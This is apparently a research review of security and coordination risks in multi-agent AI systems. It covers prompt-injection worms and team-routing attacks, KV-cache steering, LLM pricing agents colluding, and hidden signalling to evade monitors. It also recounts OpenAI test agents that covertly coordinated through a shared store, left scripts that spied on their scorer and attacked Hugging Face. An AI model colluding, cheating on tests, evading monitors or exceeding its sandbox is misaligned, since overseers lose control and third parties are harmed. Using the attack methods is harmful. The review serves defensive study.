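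The same text also spread through a simulated town, where agents met in random pairs and one of them started infected. The infection reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. Each infected agent met one other per turn, so the number of infections could at most double each turn, and reaching 50 agents took at least six turns. The spread depended on the agents' memory, which retrieved only three items at a time. If the text did not also trick the model that rated memories into giving it the top score, it dropped out of memory and the infection died out.

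Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, borrow a formula from epidemiology to describe when an outbreak grows. Suppose an infected agent exposes d others before it recovers or someone shuts it down, and each of them adopts the instruction with probability q. The expected number of new infections per infected agent is

R₀ = dq.

If R₀ is below 1, the outbreak ends after an average of 1/(1 − R₀) infections, counting the first. With q = 0.4 and d = 2, the average is five agents. With d = 3, R₀ is 1.2 and the outbreak can spread through much of the population. On a forum, d could be the number of agents that read it. The formula treats each exposure as independent, which is optimistic for a team of identical models, since a text that works on one copy will probably work on the next.

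Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active copies, rather than on a toy team. They ran the tests on an isolated network. The worm gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into a settings file that the agent loads whenever it starts, so restarting the agent doesn't remove them. The agent then passes the instructions on in ordinary conversation. Across 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, rising to 82% when the infected agent recommended a poisoned add-on. The worm spread up to five steps from the first victim. It tended to die out when it relied on agents repeating its text, because each model reworded the text a little. A link to a web page doesn't change as agents pass it on.

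Removing the original attacker may not be enough once it has influenced other agents. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers from infected agents, which started with the right answer but changed it after talking to others. In one experiment, they neutralised only the attackers after the first round of discussion. By the third round, attacks through poisoned memory succeeded 11% more often, and attacks through tools 30% more often, than when the researchers also treated the infected agents.

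An attack can spread between agents without the attacker tapping a channel between them, because the first victim relays it through its normal interface. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about several infectious attacks, including one in which a single doctored image spread to more than a million simulated agents. Pengfei He and colleagues showed in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) that intercepting and altering one agent's messages can also be enough to compromise a team. Encryption and signatures protect well against interception, but they don't stop a relayed attack, because it comes from a legitimate member of the team.

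### Whether agents trust their colleagues too much

Messaging between agents is more dangerous if they obey each other more readily than they obey users or documents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) by sending 18 models available in July 2025 the same command, which was meant to install malware. Seventeen models ran it when it came from a user, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

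The result is weaker than the headline figure of 100% implies. A model counted as vulnerable if it complied once in up to 18 tries (six wordings, with up to three runs of each), so the test doesn't measure how often a model obeyed its peers. Only three models behaved differently from one route to another. All three were more compliant with a peer than with a document, but if each difference were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

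The sender wasn't the only difference between the routes. In the peer test, the first agent found the command in a poisoned document and passed it to a second agent because it had no command-line access itself. The second agent's only job was to execute what it received and return the output, so it may have complied for that reason rather than out of any special trust in other agents. Five models ran the command when it came from the user even though they had recognised it as malicious, so recognition alone wasn't much protection on that route either.

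Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison using newer models. In each of 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling medical records, the agent could either take a specific harmful action or complete the task safely. The agent received the harmful aim either as a direct request or as another agent's unfinished work, with the harmful action ready to execute and a single instruction to continue. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent took the harmful action.

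| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each scenario ran only once per condition, but the difference for DeepSeek is hard to attribute to chance because nine scenarios went from harmless to harmful and none changed the other way. For Qwen, two scenarios changed in one direction and one in the other. A model that almost never starts something harmful may therefore still finish what someone else started, and testing it on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal this.

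The form of the inherited work strongly affected whether the recipient did harm. When the researchers cut the history short, DeepSeek did no harm in 60 runs, but it never completed the task safely either. In runs with GLM-5.3-flash, all six harmful outcomes from shortened histories occurred when the history ended with a complete tool call rather than partway through reasoning or text. The histories were artificial, written by a version of Qwen with weakened refusals, and the recipient received them as its own preceding activity. This is closer to taking over another agent's unfinished work than to reading its message. Wu and colleagues conclude that a recipient should recheck its authority before it carries out an inherited action.

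### Attacks that enter through the environment

An observation-only team still reads web pages, files and tool output, any of which can carry a prompt injection. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the agents that handled outside content followed injected instructions in 56 to 94% of runs. Injections were more effective in text files than in images on web pages.

The researchers wanted to get past the first agent to one that could delete files and run commands but took input only from its teammates. Two existing attacks, which had succeeded on single agents in 37 to 77% of attempts, never got a team to do either. The harmful instruction reached the first agent but went no further. In these cases the division of labour protected the team, because the agent with the dangerous tools never saw the poisoned page. Without messages, that agent would have had to read the shared files itself, which would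 have exposed it directly.

Liang and colleagues' own attack gets past this barrier by planning a route through the team. The attacker first uses ordinary-looking requests through the team's public interface to ask the agents about their roles. The agents answer so freely that the attacker can reconstruct almost perfectly who talks to whom. The attacker then writes text that looks like a legitimate subtask for each agent on that route and plants it in a web page or a file. This worked in 40 to 78% of runs, depending on the team. The table averages their results over three software frameworks, three models and two kinds of goal.

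| Shape of the team | How messages travel | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one central agent | 64% |
| Tree | Up and down a hierarchy | 61% |
| Ring | From neighbour to neighbour in a circle | 57% |
| Chain | From each agent to the next | 54% |
| Mesh | Along many overlapping links | 51% |

Teams with a hub did worst, because one well-connected agent can pass on the instruction nearly intact. The lead agent in a centralised team also catches mistakes, so its position is valuable to both attackers and defenders. More links didn't mean more risk, perhaps because agents in a mesh receive other messages that dilute or contradict the false one. The choice of model mattered about as much as how the team was connected. GPT-4o teams averaged 50% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet teams averaged 66%.

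*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller differences with five other attacks, which succeeded on average 38% of the time in chains, 40% in trees and 43% in stars. Stars were again the most vulnerable, but using a chain instead would lower the average success rate by only about five percentage points.

The attacker's success depends far more on knowing how the agents are connected than on the connections themselves. When Liang and colleagues had the first agent spread the instruction indiscriminately, the success rate for harmful goals in one tree of GPT-4o agents fell to 6%, from 46% with the planned attack. The planned attack also succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios with two published applications, though the attacker could revise the text up to ten times in each scenario. It failed against a trading team that received mostly numbers, and where the team only saved the poisoned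 text to a file that no agent read again.

### A colleague who lies about facts

A compromised agent can do damage without issuing any instructions. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could have found out because the false reports would eventually contradict honest ones.

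The models chose routes less accurately as one scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a rule that averages every report and another that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting every scout and choosing perfectly, and the models ranked in the same order in four different scenarios.

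The scripted scout was a fairly easy opponent because it lied at a steady rate, which made its record revealing, and because three honest scouts covered some of the same ground. A real attacker could tell the truth until an important decision, or lie only about things no other scout could see. More suspicion would help the listener against such an attacker, but it would also make agents slower to believe a lone dissenter who is right. Anthropic notes that people handle this conflict with institutions, for example by letting reputations build up or by discounting the testimony of interested parties. Most agents, however, have no reputation to lose because they meet as strangers.

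### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to label each message with its sender, so that the receiver can tell another agent from the user. Lee and Tiwari found that labels alone cut the success of their attack by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol blocked every attempt at first, but 76% got through after the researchers adapted the attack. Labels and marks together stopped all the attacks they tried. But these were handwritten attacks on 2024 models, and the result may not hold against attackers who adapt to the combined defence. Researchers also study attacks more than defences. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and counted 3.9 on attacks for every one on defences.

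Making agents more suspicious can also make them less cooperative. Pierre Peigné and colleagues named this effect in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), which studied malicious instructions passing through several agents in turn. They gave some agents general safety warnings and others false memories of having handled such instructions safely. Both approaches reduced the spread but tended to make the agents less willing or able to help each other. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term more broadly for any loss of efficiency or performance caused by tighter controls and monitoring. The size of the tax presumably depends on how much a team relies on unusual requests, since a wary agent will refuse those.

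Newer filters try to limit how much a defence disrupts the agents' work by correcting infected agents instead of cutting them off. Zhou and colleagues train a network to spot attackers and infected agents from the pattern of their messages over time. Their system replaces an attacker with a copy of an honest agent and has a language model correct what infected agents wrote. With GPT-4o-mini agents, this reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 68% to 2% and of memory attacks from 38% to 6%. In the same tests, an older filter that expels suspects made the agents more vulnerable to misleading prompts on maths problems, raising the attack's success rate from 18% to 36%.

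Yan and colleagues' filter traces an infection back to its source, corrects the text there and has the affected agents redo their later steps. In chains of agents, it lowered average attack success from 38% to 10%. They also tested Zhou and colleagues' filter, which let through 18 to 20% of tool attacks, a much higher share than in its designers' own tests. The two tests used different teams and attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. Liang and colleagues report that their prototype blocks 94.8% of their attack's spread, but they tested it on one framework with one model, and it may also block less elsewhere.

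Signed identities address a narrower problem. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents publish cards describing their skills, which other agents can read to choose a partner. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose between two cards for booking flights. The models picked the card with the more positive description about 98% of the time. They also preferred a card that repeated its description three times to an ordinary card in 90% of cases. These are small tests of older models, but they show that an agent can be chosen for the wording of its card without proving the skills it claims.

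Newer versions of A2A let publishers sign their cards. A signature can stop an impostor from copying a trusted agent's card, but it doesn't make a flattering description true. Like a car's certificate, it also remains valid after someone compromises the agent. Wu and colleagues consider authentication insufficient because a recognised sender may be passing on an unsafe plan. Identity is more useful after an attack. The survey of agentic AI and cybersecurity describes BlockA2A, which ties agents' messages to verifiable identities and tamper-resistant logs so that operators can trace a message to its sender and withdraw that agent's access.

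Limiting what an infected agent can do may be more reliable than trying to recognise every bad message. OpenClaw had a sandbox, which restricts an agent's access to the computer it runs on, and turning it on stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm completely. But none of the public configurations they examined had the critical controls switched on, probably because people install these agents to let them use their files and programs.

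Isolation also has to cover unintended channels. After reports that OpenAI agents with separate tasks had coordinated through shared message boards, Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents. In one widely used program, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over the default network. Turning off network access closed that route, and each agent could still work on its own machine.

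### Messages that a filter cannot read

All these filters depend on agents exchanging text. Some experimental teams of agents instead pass on part of the model's internal working memory, a large set of numbers called the key-value cache. This saves the work of turning reasoning into words and back, and may preserve information that words would lose. Cars also exchange numbers in fixed places, but an acceleration value enters only one term of a formula, whereas the cache shapes everything the receiving agent goes on to write.

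Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, attacked a team of four Qwen3-4B agents that worked in this way. They first ran the team on the same problems with and without an ordinary text attack and recorded how its internal numbers changed. From those differences they derived a direction u, and then added a multiple of it to the numbers passing between two agents in a clean run:

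z ← z + αu,

where z is the original set of numbers and α sets the strength. The team received no hostile text in that run, so a filter that reads prompts and messages would have had nothing to find.

On school maths problems, the team's accuracy fell from 87% to as low as 2.7%. The original text attack never lowered it below 21%. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 91% to zero, which is worse than random guessing. The team still produced answers in the expected form, so the attack had done more than scramble the output. These results come from the most damaging of the many settings the researchers tried, and the method of finding u made a large difference. A simple average of the recorded changes sometimes had no harmful effect, and in a few cases accuracy rose slightly.

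The attacker in this experiment needs to read and alter the numbers the agents exchange while the team is running, either by breaking into the computers that host the team or by supplying some of the software that transfers the numbers. That is much harder than planting a sentence on a web page. Encrypting and signing the numbers in transit would stop an attacker with access only to the connection, but not an insider at either end. A team that communicates this way also leaves no readable log, so an operator who saw accuracy collapse would have trouble telling an attack from an ordinary fault.

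## Collusion with and without a private channel

Agents can also do harm when none of them is compromised. If several sellers leave their pricing to software, each program may do what its owner wants while the programs together overcharge customers. An obvious remedy is to stop the programs from messaging each other, but whether that works depends on how well sellers can coordinate just by watching each other's prices.

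### Why a visible price can be enough

Economists often study this question with Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product each choose a price and buyers go to the cheapest. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, used a version with 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit. Production costs nothing, prices are whole numbers, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share the buyers equally.

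If two sellers play this game once, competition drives the price to almost zero, because at any higher price each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. Together they would earn the most at a price of 100, which brings in 300 × 100 = 30,000, or 15,000 each.

If they meet round after round, undercutting has a cost. A seller that drops to 99 takes every buyer and earns 29,700 in that round, a gain of 14,700. But if its rival then charges next to nothing from the next round on, it loses 15,000 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's, which can also stand for the chance that there is a next round. Staying at 100 is worth

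15,000 (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 15,000 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 29,700 if δ is above about 0.495. With n sellers, each earns only 30,000/n by keeping the price up, while one that undercuts still takes nearly everything. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, show that δ must then be at least 1 − 1/n.

Sellers can collude without sending messages. Each seller only has to notice when a rival cuts its price, and expect rivals to notice its own cuts. Collusion is also easier to sustain when rivals can react quickly. If prices stay fixed for ten rounds at a time, a cheating seller earns extra profit for all ten, and the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to 0.93. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk so that auctions would be larger and rarer, making it more tempting to cheat on a collusive price. Software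 that changes prices every minute makes cheating less tempting.

Hiding prices makes collusion harder but doesn't rule it out. Suppose two sellers each see only their own sales, and demand disappears by chance in any given round with probability μ. A seller with no sales can't tell whether demand disappeared or its rival cut prices. If it never retaliated, the rival could undercut it without being punished, so the sellers have to fight occasional price wars even when neither cheats. They can still keep prices high between wars if δ is at least 1/(2(1 − μ)), which is 0.625 if demand disappears in one round out of five.

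The theory doesn't predict which price the sellers will choose. If they can sustain 100, they can also sustain 60 or 30, or they can compete. Talking doesn't change what a seller gains by cheating, since no court will enforce a promise to fix prices, but it can help sellers settle on the same price.

### What people do with and without talk

Fonseca and Normann had 168 students play this game in fixed groups. Most groups played first without talking and then with a minute of typed chat before each round. After round 20 of each phase, the chance of another round was 5/6.

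| Sellers | δ needed to sustain a price of 100 | Average price without talk | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

With δ at 5/6, up to six sellers should be able to sustain a price of 100. Without chat, only pairs kept prices well above cost. Groups of four had enough to lose from a price war to make collusion worthwhile, so they probably lacked a way to agree on a price and reassure one another, which chat provided. Chat even raised prices among eight sellers, who should have profited from undercutting one another, although their average price had fallen to 39 by the last five rounds.

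Talking raised the price by 75 points for four sellers but by only 43 for two, who could already collude fairly well without talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, point out that firms may be less inclined to form a cartel where tacit collusion is easy.

The content of the messages matters too. In a related experiment, Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020, *Communication and Market Sharing*) found that prices rose only slightly when sellers could exchange hard information, meaning facts that others can verify, but substantially when they could exchange soft information, such as statements of intent. Sellers can often see past prices without exchanging messages, but they can't see each other's intentions.

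### Algorithms that learn from prices alone

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether simple software could learn to collude without messages in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which each seller keeps a table of estimates Q(s, p). Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging price p when the last round's prices were s. After every round, the seller updates the entry it used:

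Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here s′ is the new pair of prices, the maximum is over all possible next prices p′, and α sets the speed of learning. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one. Because s includes the rival's last price, the table can encode a rule such as "after a cut, charge less for a while". The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts for several rounds, with decreasing severity.

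Critics doubt that this would happen in practice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Calvano's team considered training complete only when the preferred price for every possible s had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. That takes 274 years at one price change a day, or about ten weeks at one a minute. A firm could train the software in a simulated market first, but would need a good model of its customers and rivals. Competitors may also be able to exploit the trained algorithm. Other researchers found that the result depends on how much the algorithms experiment, how their designers set them up, and whether the sellers use the same algorithm.

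Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other learning algorithms in an all-or-nothing market like the one with 300 buyers. They ran every pairing for ten million rounds, including each algorithm against a copy of itself. Prices became competitive in 25 of the 28 pairings, although some took millions of rounds. The clearest exception was two copies of an algorithm called UCB, which kept prices near the highest allowed. In Calvano's market, by contrast, products differed slightly, so a cheaper seller didn't win every buyer. Learning from prices can therefore lead to collusion, but it usually doesn't in an all-or-nothing market.

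### Language-model sellers that see only prices

Language models don't need the long training period because they have already learned a great deal about pricing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The agents couldn't message each other, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation.

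The agents set prices above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers compared. When the researchers repeatedly stressed long-run profit, the agents came close to the highest profit they could jointly earn. When the researchers noted that a lower price usually sells more, the agents set lower prices. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

To find out why agents kept prices high, researchers reset games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the gap between cost and the price that maximizes joint profit. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. Concern about price wars therefore helped keep prices high.

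The punishment was mild. Under the profit-focused instructions, an agent changed its price by about a tenth as much as its rival had in the previous round. Because the agent's own prices tended to persist, a lasting 10-cent cut by the rival would eventually lower the agent's price by about 2 cents. Undercutting would probably have been profitable against such a weak response, so the agents' expectation of a price war may matter more than any price war they would actually start. These averages could, however, hide a sharper reaction to a large cut.

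Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in the same kind of market, using a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The competitive and joint-profit prices below follow from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Price reached | Rounds until stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 542 |
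| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | Not within 1,000 |

They conclude that collusion fails with five sellers, whose price they put only 3% above the competitive level. But they measured every group against the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The correct competitive price for five is 1.31, and the sellers charged about 15% more than that, though this may reflect a failure to find the competitive price rather than collusion. The three sellers charged exactly 2.00, the price that maximizes their joint profit, perhaps with some luck, since 2.00 is also a natural round number to settle on.

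Hiding a rival's past prices reduced overcharging, but the size of the effect varied. When one of two DeepSeek sellers couldn't see its rival's past prices, the overcharge fell from 22% to 7%. With GPT-5-mini, it fell only from 57% to 42%. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices cut the excess roughly in half in one market. In another, they paired two differently designed agents and hid the rival's prices from only one. The market price late in the run averaged 0.26, down from 0.36 when both agents could see prices, but still well above the competitive level of at most about 0.13. The agent that couldn't see prices had apparently learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. They ran each version of this pairing only once.

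### Adding a message channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of messages directly. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Five GPT-4.1 agents sold metal that cost them $80 per lot to five others that valued it at $100, so the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round.

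With messages, sellers asked for higher prices, and the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without. But their total profit was lower, at $451 compared with $613. They made an estimated 43 sales with messages and 79 without, based on dividing profit by the margin on each trade. The messages seem to have helped sellers hold out together for a high price that buyers often refused. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both prices and profits, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

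Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game in which each paid the same wholesale price. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but it doesn't report the price levels. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs also charge the same price when competition drives it down to cost.

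Agents may propose a cartel without any hint from their users. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* describes a February 2026 report by the testing company Andon Labs on a simulated vending business. In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic attributed such behaviour to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

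### What an overseer or a court can read

Customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers talked, but the law treats the two cases differently. Fonseca and Normann explain that most jurisdictions forbid competitors to talk about prices, and that evidence of such talk is often decisive. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that tacit collusion, which involves no such talk, may not count as collusion in the legal sense.

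A readable channel can help an overseer. In the first round of Anthropic's game, one agent warned its rivals that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". An investigator who finds that message needs far less economic analysis than one who has only a list of similar prices.

Agents that collude without messages may still leave private notes, but these can reveal little. Of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues collected from their agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Asking the model isn't reliable either. When the researchers asked, GPT-4 answered that it wouldn't help a merchant collude, even though GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the experiment. Merchants could therefore use such a model in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

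Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion cut the price from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. But firms have little reason to give an instruction that eliminates nearly all their profit, and a regulator may be unable to verify that they gave it.

Reading the messages can deter collusion as well as reveal it. In some of Agrawal and colleagues' sessions, the sellers knew that another model was monitoring their messages. If this overseer found serious collusion, it limited every later message to five characters. The average trade price fell to $86.24. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the short messages left too little room to coordinate, but the warnings probably mattered more, since five characters are enough to write "96.50". When the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to shut down any agent with low margins,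 the average price was about $96 with or without the overseer.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Monitoring may also drive agents to hide their messages. Two agents could agree, for instance, that "large" means 1 and "big" means 0. Seven word choices like this can distinguish 128 prices, more than the students' game allowed, and the message would look to an overseer like an ordinary product description. Motwani and colleagues examined this danger in *Secret Collusion among Generative AI Agents* (2024). Mathew and colleagues found in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024) that rewarding models for results can encourage hidden communication. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that training agents against a monitor could do the same if developers also reward the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

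The agents need a shared code, but copies of one model may not have to arrange it in advance. In one of Anthropic's software experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. An overseer could disrupt a code based on word choice by having another program reword every message, but sellers could still signal through their prices, much as Alice signalled through her moves in the coin-matching game. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a seller that lowers its asking price by one cent during a stalemate to show that it is willing to cooperate.

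Having to hide a message can make collusion harder. In *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, human sellers who faced sanctions for forming cartels discussed price fixing less explicitly, and prices were lower when the talk was less explicit.

### What closing the channel changes

Removing messages probably slows collusion. Anthropic's agents took three rounds to agree on minimum prices, whereas Keppo and colleagues' pairs took an average of 195 rounds to meet the test for stable prices. That test required 100 rounds of similar prices, so the pairs took about 95 rounds to settle. Even so, software that changes prices hourly could settle on stable prices in four days.

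The effect of a private channel on prices depends on who is selling. For four human sellers, it made the difference between 81 and 6. No comparable figure exists for language models in a pricing game, because Anthropic tested both conditions but did not publish price levels. The auction experiment found only a small and uncertain difference.

Closing the channel also reduces the number of sellers that can collude. The limit is about two for humans, but it may be higher for language models. In Bichler and colleagues' all-or-nothing market, four agents that could see one another's prices charged the highest allowed price from round 74 onward. This was a single run, however, and three agents of the same design kept undercutting each other.

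The timing of a channel's closure also matters, because collusion can continue after communication ends. Fonseca and Normann let some groups of four talk first and then took the chat away. The average price fell from 89 to 67, while groups that had never talked averaged 6. Results varied widely across the six groups, and their prices drifted down over time, but most of the increase remained after the chat ended. An operator of software agents could erase their notes as well as close the channel, but the agents would still find the agreed price in the market's history and could start from there.

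## Records from systems in use

In an experiment, the researcher decides who attacks, with what equipment and how often. Records of systems in use show what people and agents did outside any planned test, but they seldom show how often the same thing could have happened and didn't.

### Cars, trains and aircraft

Most cars on the road can't message each other, so there is no long record of cars using messaging in ordinary traffic. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed in 2017 to require a radio for this in every new car, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission chose a standard based on mobile-phone technology and ordered the phase-out of an older one. Cars with one kind of radio can't receive messages from the other. In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted the older kind to some models since the eighth-generation Golf. These radios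 mostly warn drivers of hazards and don't control the gap to the car ahead, so the short-gap platoons that do badly in simulated attacks hardly exist outside trials.

Driverless taxis have a much longer record, and they drive mainly by their own lidar, radar and cameras. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the largest US operator, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to that June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Human drivers also coordinate mostly by watching each other, so the comparison can't show what messages would add. It also doesn't show how the cars would cope with deliberate interference, such as the lasers that hid objects from lidar in trials.

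Waymo's cars also combine observation with messaging, because they can ask remote staff for help. They could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop without help, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many asked staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and some cars stood still waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. This happened without any attack on the link between the cars and the staff.

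Railways and airlines have relied on safety messages for much longer. On Polish railways, a sequence of three radio tones makes any train in range stop. The tones don't identify their sender. In August 2023 somebody transmitted them near Szczecin and stopped about 20 trains, and similar incidents followed elsewhere in the country. PKP PLK, which runs the tracks, said passengers had not been in danger, and the main consequence was delay. Police arrested two men in Białystok over one of the later incidents.

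The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS sends radio queries and uses the replies to locate other aircraft. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received alerts about aircraft that weren't there, though no collision resulted. At a Senate hearing later that month, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, attributed the alerts to the Secret Service and the Navy, which had been testing counter-drone equipment on frequencies close to those TCAS uses, despite warnings from the Federal Aviation Administration.

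In the Polish attack, an outsider spoofed a message, while the American interference was apparently an accident. Both caused false alarms that the receivers were designed to act on at once. A train can usually stop safely in response, but a pilot who climbs or descends to avoid an aircraft that isn't there may move towards real traffic.

### How separated agents found each other

The most detailed record of AI agents coordinating comes from OpenAI's own tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart formed a group of hundreds and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research study the records on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt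 (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Each worked on its own virtual computer without internet access, but could install software packages from a shared store called Artifactory. The store kept what any agent had fetched and didn't separate users' activity, so agents that explored it could see traces of other agents' ordinary work.

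One agent found that it could create directories in the store, using only the permissions it needed to install packages. It spent about seven hours testing whether this would help it cheat. By then it had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same store. It created a directory whose name was a request for help. Other agents listed the directories, found the request and replied in the same way. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

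According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47). Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find and use the board.

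OpenAI suspects that training contributed too. It trains its models to exchange information through an official tool when they work as a team, and believes the models carried this habit over to tasks without the tool. In earlier training runs, an agent would sometimes leave a note in a shared system to help it remember something. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and write back. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

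### What the group could do that one agent couldn't

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the program that scores it. To get around this, agents in the group left scripts behind just before they finished, which would post a message to the board when the scorer started. Most of these scripts failed or went off by accident, but one reported the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used that to target their own scripts better. An agent that left such a script gained nothing from it and risked spoiling its own score.

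Agents also learned from each other's failures. One volunteered to test a way of resetting its computer and never came back. Within about ten minutes, others had posted warnings against trying it. An agent working alone could have learned of the danger only by trying the reset and ending its own run.

The board let work outlast the agents that did it. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run risky experiments for the group.

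The attack on Hugging Face spread in the same way. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to read data from one of the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined in. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

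A single agent could do some of this. In May, an agent looking for a missing file had already tried an exposed Hugging Face credential. Wijk and colleagues judge that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. The scoring scripts are good evidence for this, because an agent that has stopped running can't read its own report. The judgement is harder to check for other milestones, because nobody tested separate agents with the same total budget and access but no board. Anthropic's search for software flaws also left this question open.

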